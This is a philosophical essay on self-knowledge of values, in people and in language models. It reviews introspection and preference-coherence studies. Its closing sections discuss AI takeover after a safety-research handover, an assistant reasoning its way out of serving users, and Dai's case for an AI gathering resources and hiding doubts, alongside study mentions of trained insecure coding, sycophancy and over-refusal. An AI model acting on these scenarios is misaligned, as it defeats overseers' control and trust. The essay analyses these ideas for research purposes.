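|---|---|---|---|
| One valuation is right 95% of the time, and a second doesn't help | 386 | 496 | Her values stayed the same |
| One valuation is right 75% of the time, but two are right 95% | 911 | 496 | Her values changed |
| Even two valuations are right only 60% of the time | 1,071 | 1,181 | She has no consistent values to find |

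Ana may have stopped believing that she loved operating without her values changing. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who thinks he values power, then feels unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on other people to get it and realises that he would always have felt this way. They give ageing and pregnancy, in which the body starts to produce different signals, as examples of values themselves changing.

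The man who wanted power may never have had the chance to step on anyone, so his past signals might not include any squeamishness. Saying that he always had this value is a claim about the signals he would have had if he had been given the chance, so the valuation must predict signals as well as summarise them.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that the compression could fail, since they consider it an empirical claim that a consistent valuation describes people's reward signals well. If it doesn't, they say, the sceptic about actual values is entirely correct. One of them added, in reply to a reader, that people value many different things, and that some of their estimates may represent something real while others don't. For example, Ana's signals might show clearly that she cares about her patients but show no consistent way of weighing manual work against evenings at home.

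Even a successful compression might leave a person's values slightly indefinite. The discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to the temperature in a simple model of a gas, where the temperature produces the particles' speeds. Someone who knew every particle's speed would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature, and nothing else in the gas would remove that uncertainty. The temperature is still useful for predicting what the gas will do.

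### A drug rush and a broken screen

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* argues that someone who feels a drug rush should conclude that the drug is interfering with his reward signals, not that his values have suddenly changed. Similarly, a viewer who sees half her television screen turn blue assumes the set is faulty, because she knows televisions fail this way.

Steven Byrnes objected that some people say they love the drug. He thinks they and the people who disown the rush both find the drug appealing, but only the first group like the idea of themselves pursuing it. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, he explains that people tend to regard motives that fit their self-image as their own desires, and other motives as urges from outside. He also imagines someone whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired. At first the man treats the tiredness as an interference, but eventually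 he gives up on his work and decides he wants to sleep. He then regards the desire to sleep as his own, although the pill is still causing it.

One reply in the discussion was that the idea of taking the drug also produces reward signals, so a good valuation would cover both the drug and the idea. This is true, but it doesn't show which signals are false.

A better test is whether the signal varies with what is happening. The chess agent learns nothing from the jammed sensor because the sensor reads 1 whether the agent wins or loses. If a drug makes a wedding, a bus queue and an empty room feel equally wonderful, the feeling is no evidence that the person values bus queues, regardless of his opinion of drugs. But he might still value the rush itself, which he feels only when he takes the drug. A signal caused by a chemical isn't necessarily false. If an antidepressant restores a woman's pleasure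 in her friends' company, most people would say it has repaired her signals.

Addiction also makes it unclear which brain signals should count as reward signals. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, point out that addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over, sometimes when they think the drug is nasty and worthless but still want it intensely. The valuation that best fits Leo's record may put heroin at the top if his cravings count as reward signals, but much lower if only his pleasures do. Wentworth and Lorell don't say exactly which signals they mean.

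### Salt-starved rats

Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge on rats that had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a lever appeared just before each rat got a squirt of intensely salty water in its mouth. The rats hated the water and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then made them short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

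Salt was bad for these rats and then good, which looks like a change of values. One reader thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had always valued keeping their bodies in balance. Another replied that Wentworth and Lorell's test settles this, because we should prefer whichever description compresses the reward signals better. If the rats' salt levels rose and fell a hundred times, "salt is good when you are short of it" would be much shorter than a list of a hundred changes. But after one change, the two descriptions may be about equally long.

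Many changes in people's values happen only once. Suppose Dora has a child, and pregnancy makes babies rewarding to her. Wentworth and Lorell would count this as a change of values, but we could also say that she always valued whatever suited her hormones, as the rats always valued balance. If we allow such descriptions, hardly anyone's values change, but if we rule out every valuation that refers to bodily states, people's values change whenever they get hungry. We can't determine from the signals alone which valuations to allow.

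The rats also wanted the salt before it had ever rewarded them, so they weren't relying only on past rewards. The lever may have made them think of salt, and the thought may have been rewarding now that they needed it. If something similar happens in people, imagined outcomes can also be evidence about their values. Wentworth's advice to notice what you yearn for assumes this.

### Do people's desires converge on anything?

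Byrnes also objects to the idea that people learn about their values. Learning about something implies that there is a fact about it and that your beliefs are gradually approaching that fact. He agrees that people's desires shift as they think, but doubts that those desires are approaching anything.

He gives his reasons in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. He argues that how good or bad a thought seems depends ultimately on innate drives, such as hunger and the wish for admiration. As people reflect, they also come to like or dislike ways of reflecting. Someone who starts to like the rule "trust your gut" will do the rest of her thinking differently. Her reflection has no fixed outcome, unlike deduction from mathematical axioms, and she might reach any of several conclusions or cycle among them without settling. Byrnes prefers to define a person's values as whatever she sincerely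 says they are, and accepts that they may have little influence on what she does.

Wentworth and Lorell could reply that their test doesn't require reflection to converge, because Ana's signals might compress well even if she never worked out what they had in common. This reply is weaker if her conclusions affect her later signals. If she decides that she admires thrift, saving money may start to feel good, and her record will seem to confirm what she decided.

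Other people can also shape an agent's reward signals. One reader imagined a child whose friends admire hard work, so doing her duty makes her feel good. With different parents, she might have learned to love solving puzzles. Her signals could compress perfectly in either life. She could still have actual values, since people needn't be born with them, but her signals wouldn't reveal a value she had before she met her friends.

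Another reader imagined losing all his reward signals and getting a device for programming new ones. He would probably use his beliefs about his values to recreate his old responses. The reply compared this to restoring a lost database from a backup, which doesn't mean that the backup is the original in normal use. That is a fair answer about normal use, but in the imagined case, programming the signals from his beliefs would also make any false belief about his values true.

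### Does the theorem about behaviour apply here too?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and simplicity alone can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. Reward signals can't identify an agent's values either if the signals can be false, even though we could measure the signal Omar gets from cake without assuming anything about how rational he is. In Everitt and Hutter's formula, the observed reward depends on both the utility function and the distortion. Omar's positive signal could mean that he loves cake and the signal is accurate, or that he hates cake and the signal is reversed. Whatever utility function we choose, some distortion would produce the signals we recorded.

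Wentworth and Lorell can answer that the reversed explanation isn't a rival. On their account, Omar's values are whatever compactly describes his signals, so there is no further fact that the signals could misrepresent. Similarly, saying that the television is showing the exact negative of a squirgle, reversed, describes the same pictures in a more complicated way.

This is a good answer, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that people value what their positive signals reinforce, which addiction makes doubtful. The second, which we need if we want to set some signals aside as false, is that most of the others are accurate. These are normative assumptions, though weaker than the ones we need to infer values from behaviour alone. The theorem therefore shows that the compression test needs assumptions like these, but it doesn't refute the test. Two valuations might also compress the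 record about equally well, which is a problem for Dennett's account of desires too.

### How people divide up their options

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that a reward signal is only a number at a particular time, so something else has to connect it to an object. For example, a positive signal at 12:40 doesn't show whether Omar's pleasure was about the cake, the company or the break from work. Aronowitz argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide the world into kinds of situation and option, a division researchers call a state space.

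Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that separating meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" The question affects what she eats, since she might choose differently if she instead asked whether to have something spicy. She also still divides her days at sunset, not midnight. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life.

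The argument requires that such divisions don't all come from a person's present rewards, and there is evidence that some have other sources. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press the key when a moving person changed direction, which fits how the two languages use verbs of motion. But this experiment concerned language, and Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether people's past values persist in how they divide up their options.

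She is right that reward alone doesn't identify what a person values, but it is less clear that the divisions are themselves values. Most people plan by the days of the week without caring about the week for its own sake. If Masha can eat a cheeseburger without discomfort and wouldn't mind no longer asking her question, asking it seems to be only a habit. If she would miss it, she still cares about something in her old life, and the habit is evidence of that.

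In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that birds are much safer with a visible coating. If he regularly overlooks distinctions like this, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. But he may instead be bad at applying what he knows. If we remind him about the coating and he is dismayed and changes his order, he probably cared about birds all along.

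### What would test the claim

To test Wentworth and Lorell's account, researchers could record one person's reward signals in many situations, fit a valuation to half of them and use it to predict the rest. They would need to decide in advance which brain signals count and which terms the valuation may use. They could then compare the valuation with a model that predicted the signals using only her bodily state and recent mood. If the valuation did no better, she would have no consistent values in this sense. If it did much better, researchers could check whether her beliefs about herself moved closer to it over the years. If they didn't, her beliefs would probably be about something other than the valuation.

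Explaining away is easier to test. Researchers could serve people insects, tell half of them about the reflex, and see whether that half became less sure they dislike insects. A positive result would show that people treat disgust as evidence of their values, but not that they have values of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe.

An experiment could also compare Byrnes's explanation of the drug rush with the explanation that people disown the feeling because they know a chemical is causing it. Everyone would take the same mildly pleasant medicine and get the same account of how it works, but some would hear that admirable people use it and others that disreputable people do. If Byrnes is right, the second group should disown the feeling more, whereas if the other explanation is right, both groups should disown it equally. The experiments on the true self give some reason to expect a difference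 between the groups.

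## Can an AI system be ignorant of its own values?

Nobody can check Ana's or Omar's beliefs about themselves against a known answer. Researchers can come closer to doing this with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever it reads. They can train a preference into the model, check that its choices follow that preference, and then ask it what it prefers. They know which preference they tried to train, but they can't read it directly from the model the way Clippy's engineer can read the utility slot.

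### A taste in washing machines

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained language models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, needs a washing machine. The researchers gave him random weights for five features, such as noise and price, and scored each machine by

utility = sum over features of (weight × position of the feature in its range),

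where the position runs from 0 to 1. Suppose Gregor's weights are −0.8 for noise and −0.3 for price, and two machines are otherwise alike. The loudest and cheapest scores −0.8, and the quietest and most expensive scores −0.3, so the model should pick the quiet one for him. In training, the model saw pairs of machines and the right choices, but never the weights. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, to state the weights as numbers.

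Early in the training of a model with 32 billion parameters, the preference weights implied by its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But the weights the model reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later in training, the correlation for its choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for its reports to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe its preferences. So at the earlier stage, the model acted on a preference it could not accurately report.

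Atkinson and colleagues think this happens because of where the preference is stored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a preference stored in a late layer may come too late for the mechanisms that put things into words. A smaller model never learned to report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. In the more accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the less accurate models).

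This resembles the inner sense account of self-knowledge. But an accurate report might instead come from memory. In an earlier experiment of this kind, two models reported their trained-in weights with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training may also have stored facts about those preferences, which the models then recalled as they would recall the capital of France. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found is some evidence against this, since a separately stored fact would not need to play any part in choosing.

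The larger limitation is that the preferences are Gregor's. A model that has learned that he hates noise need not care about noise itself.

Other experiments train tendencies that belong to the model. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three experimental designs that Betley and colleagues introduced earlier that year. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure computer code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Although the training never described these tendencies, the risk-taking model's answers matched its training every time, and the coding model's did 85% of the time. In the word game, the answers matched 66% of the time when the secret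 word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

Betley and colleagues had already found that models could describe tendencies nobody had told them about. The new experiments suggest that a simple change inside a model may be enough to produce such descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and the pattern for risk was almost unrelated to the one for insecure code. Perhaps the pattern for risk pushes the model towards risk in everything it writes, including one-word answers about itself. Its answer would then be true and have the same cause as its gambles, but the model could give it without examining itself. The word game is harder to explain this way, because some of the questions asked for a definition or a film title instead of the word.

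### Does a model know itself better than it knows other models?

A model could also describe itself accurately by knowing what AI systems are usually like. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and how this varies across exam subjects. The model had to predict its own rates, and the researchers compared its predictions with several others.

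| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own, after seeing a record of its other results | 0.19 |
| Its own, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| What it expects of capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predict about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
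| The average of how the other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. A model's predictions also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 versus 0.27). Larger, more capable models did no better on this measure, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed the models' answers in one way. When a high rate would be harmful, models gave themselves rates about 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. People in Lee and Feldman's study also gave flattering answers about themselves.

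On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that they had little individual character to know. On others, where models acted as agents following a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to each model. The models predicted their own behavior poorly on these evaluations too, but they had seen only the beginning of each long task.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

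Some evidence suggests that models do have some self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own responses better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Jack Lindsey inserted concepts into a model's internal activity, and the model sometimes detected them. When the concept was text in capital letters, the model described it as an "overly intense, high-volume concept". But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than another model's judgements did.

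These results may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to detect something in its processing of a single prompt, but that no single step represents how often it would give in to users across hundreds of conversations. People have similar trouble recognizing their own lasting tendencies.

Questionnaires give similar results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models 300 questions about habits such as refusing too often or adding unwanted warnings. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour, though the correlation was higher for wordiness (0.40). *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to a detailed questionnaire predicted their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's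 intentions predict theirs. When the questionnaire and the test took place in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted how much models flattered the user, but they still predicted a measure of honesty.

All these studies test whether a model can forecast its own behaviour, which is harder than knowing what it values. A person may value honesty, know that they do, and still have no idea how often they would lie to avoid an argument.

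### Are the preferences stable enough to be wrong about?

A model can be ignorant of its values only if it has some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using the formula

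P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Such utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, like the stamp collector's preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

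Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. If the fitted utilities are its values, a sincere denial would mean the model is wrong about its own values. But the researchers derived the exchange rate by fitting curves to many separate choices, and the model may never have compared the two populations in any other setting.

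Their method also hides one kind of instability. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) checked for this before measuring preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, switched its choice 78% of the time when they reversed the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same choice in both orders on only 57.5% of the questions. They required at least five of six models to choose consistently on each question, and 90 of the 200 candidate questions failed.

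Several other studies found that models' answers depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a finding by Rozen and colleagues that how consistent models' values appear depends on the method of questioning. Mazeika and colleagues set aside models whose answers produced no consistent curve and fitted a smooth curve to GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that models were extremely patient in such choices but "behaviorally unstable".

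Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim about coherence more directly. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations on each, three with less of whatever made the outcome attractive and three with more. A model that would rather have a river cleaned up than a library kept open, for example, should still choose the river if the clean-up is more thorough. The researchers had models choose between each of the seven versions of 100 statements and 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of a statement with an alternative, a model passed if improving the outcome in the statement never made the model less likely to choose it.

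On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Larger models did not always pass more often, as the results for three versions of GPT-5.4 show.

| | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, since a model passes if its choices don't change at all as the statements improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. But their choices did not reliably reflect these improvements when they compared the outcome with something else. They did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on saving lives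 and species.

Several rankings might explain a model's choices when no single ranking can. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models who should die when a runaway car must hit one of two people. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random errors in following a single ranking could not explain such patterns.

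Voting can produce the same kind of circle. Imagine that the model answers from each of these rankings a third of the time, with the person it would sacrifice first at the top:

1. athlete, executive, old woman
2. executive, old woman, athlete
3. old woman, athlete, executive

Each ranking is consistent, yet the model picks the athlete over the executive, the executive over the woman, and the woman over the athlete, each two times in three. If asked for its ranking, the model could truthfully give any of the three, but each would misdescribe about 44% of its choices. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking in these dilemmas, while other models needed two to five.

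Having several rankings does not show that a model has several sets of values. It also took several rankings to explain some models' answers about which American city has more people, a question unrelated to values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

### Do the preferences do anything?

A model's ranking of outcomes might be consistent yet affect only its answers to questions about outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences, and the resulting rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what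 was at stake.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which could easily be chance. When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, its entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

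People don't always work harder for an outcome they prefer either, and a model might treat the sponsor as fictional. But since values have to guide choices, the experiment is a reason to doubt that these rankings describe what the models value. The aversion to harm is a better candidate for a value, because it affected the models' work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences estimated from models' answers did not reliably predict their choices in the last round of economic games, especially about how much money they would earn.

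Babu and colleagues asked whether a model's description of itself contains enough information to reproduce its preferences. Ten models wrote self-descriptions, and other models read them and answered 110 questions. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a fresh copy of a model matched the original at 0.979, while unrelated models matched it at about 0.89. Reading the description brought the other models no closer on average. Reading a list of the original model's answers raised their match to at least 0.955, so they could follow instructions about preferences when the instructions were specific enough.

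The self-descriptions may have been true but too general to settle 110 particular choices, as Ana's description of herself might be. Descriptions worked much better when the researchers had first given the model writing them explicit preferences to adopt. Reading their own descriptions also changed the models, whose score fell from 0.979 to 0.918, although unrelated prose of the same length had nearly as large an effect.

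A model could still be wrong about some of its preferences. Models nearly always choose the better of two versions of the same outcome, so a model that denied preferring the better one would be mistaken. A false self-description about religion or personal freedom may be harder to identify, because the model's choices may not support any one description.

### Misaligned without knowing it

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models accepts that Claude may have flawed values without being aware of it. Claude might not know that it has a certain value, which would be ignorance of its actual values. Or it might know that it has the value but not see that it is flawed, which would be ignorance of its correct values.

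One writer on AI safety defines a misaligned AI system as one that pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. The system is "unknowingly misaligned" if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will behave this way and that it has the goals behind this behaviour. For example, an assistant might be helpful and honest until people hand over their safety research to it, and then try to take control. Before the handover, it might sincerely predict that it would keep helping, while people who had tested it knew that it would not.

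The writer makes a rough guess at how common this would be among misaligned systems, by multiplying three probabilities:

- 25% that the system is poor at introspection
- 30% that it has not worked out its goals by reflection
- 60% that people have learned more about its goals than it has

The product is 4.5%, though the writer calls these probabilities very quick guesses. The product also depends on how the conditions are related. A system that is poor at introspection may well be poor at reflection too. If that raised the second probability to 60%, the product would be 9%.

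The definition equates knowing one's alignment with being able to predict one's conduct. This is reasonable if the concern is what the system will do, and it fits Dennett's account of desires as patterns that help us predict behaviour. But it leaves out much of what people mean by knowing their values. Leo can predict that he will take heroin tomorrow, which doesn't settle whether he values it. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, an outside model predicted another model's behaviour from its record better than that model did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). A system could therefore learn to predict its own misconduct from a file of test results, without any special access to what it cares about.

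The definition also misclassifies some changes in values as ignorance. The writer allows that encountering something new might change how a system tends to act. If the system acquires a goal only then, it was wrong about its future, as Dora would be if she predicted that she would always want to stay childless, but it may have been right about its values at the time. Because the definition compares the system with its overseers, it also doesn't count a system as unknowingly misaligned if nobody has discovered its bad goal.

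One reader suggested that a model might contain several personas, each with its own goals. The helpful persona might know itself well but know nothing about another that long conversations could bring out. Whether the model would then be ignorant of its own values depends on whether we identify it with the persona that is speaking or with everything its training makes possible.

### An AI system that thinks about its goals

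An AI system could change its view of its own goals by reflecting on them. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, imagines a future assistant that is kind, follows instructions and thinks carefully through long tasks. Careful work involves asking what each step is for, so the assistant may eventually ask why it is carrying out the user's request. It doesn't know exactly what larger goal the request serves, and it has good reason to find out, since misunderstanding a goal wastes effort. It might conclude that helping users was never its main goal. Reasoning about situations very unlike those in its training could also lead it to apply its values in ways its developers never intended.

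A reader objected that people can ask why they get thirsty but can't decide to stop being thirsty, and that models are trained so heavily to follow instructions that this tendency might be just as hard to reason away. Herd replied that people on hunger strike do override their original drives, and sometimes die for goals they adopted by reasoning. His example shows that reasoning can change what an agent does, but hunger strikers still feel hungry and haven't discovered that they never wanted food. If the assistant reasoned its way to a goal, it might have discovered something about the goals it already had or simply adopted a new one, and we couldn't tell which from its own account. In 2025, Herd could find no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about goals affects a model.

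Wei Dai argues that an AI system could have reason to doubt its values even without any flaw in its training. Philosophers disagree about what values are, and on some views an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection. A system that took this view seriously couldn't be sure that its real values matched those of any human being. It might then think it should gather resources and keep its options open, as Dai thinks a careful person should, instead of simply serving people. He worries that training a system to be certain it should serve people might teach it to suppress or hide such doubts.

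One reply is that this treats the system as an independent agent. Developers could instead have one system study philosophy while others follow instructions, and none of them would ask what it ultimately wants. Dai's argument also concerns what the system should value, so it could apply to a system that knew exactly what it values now. If that system's conclusions depended on the order in which it considered things, as Tess's do, there might be nothing definite for it to discover.
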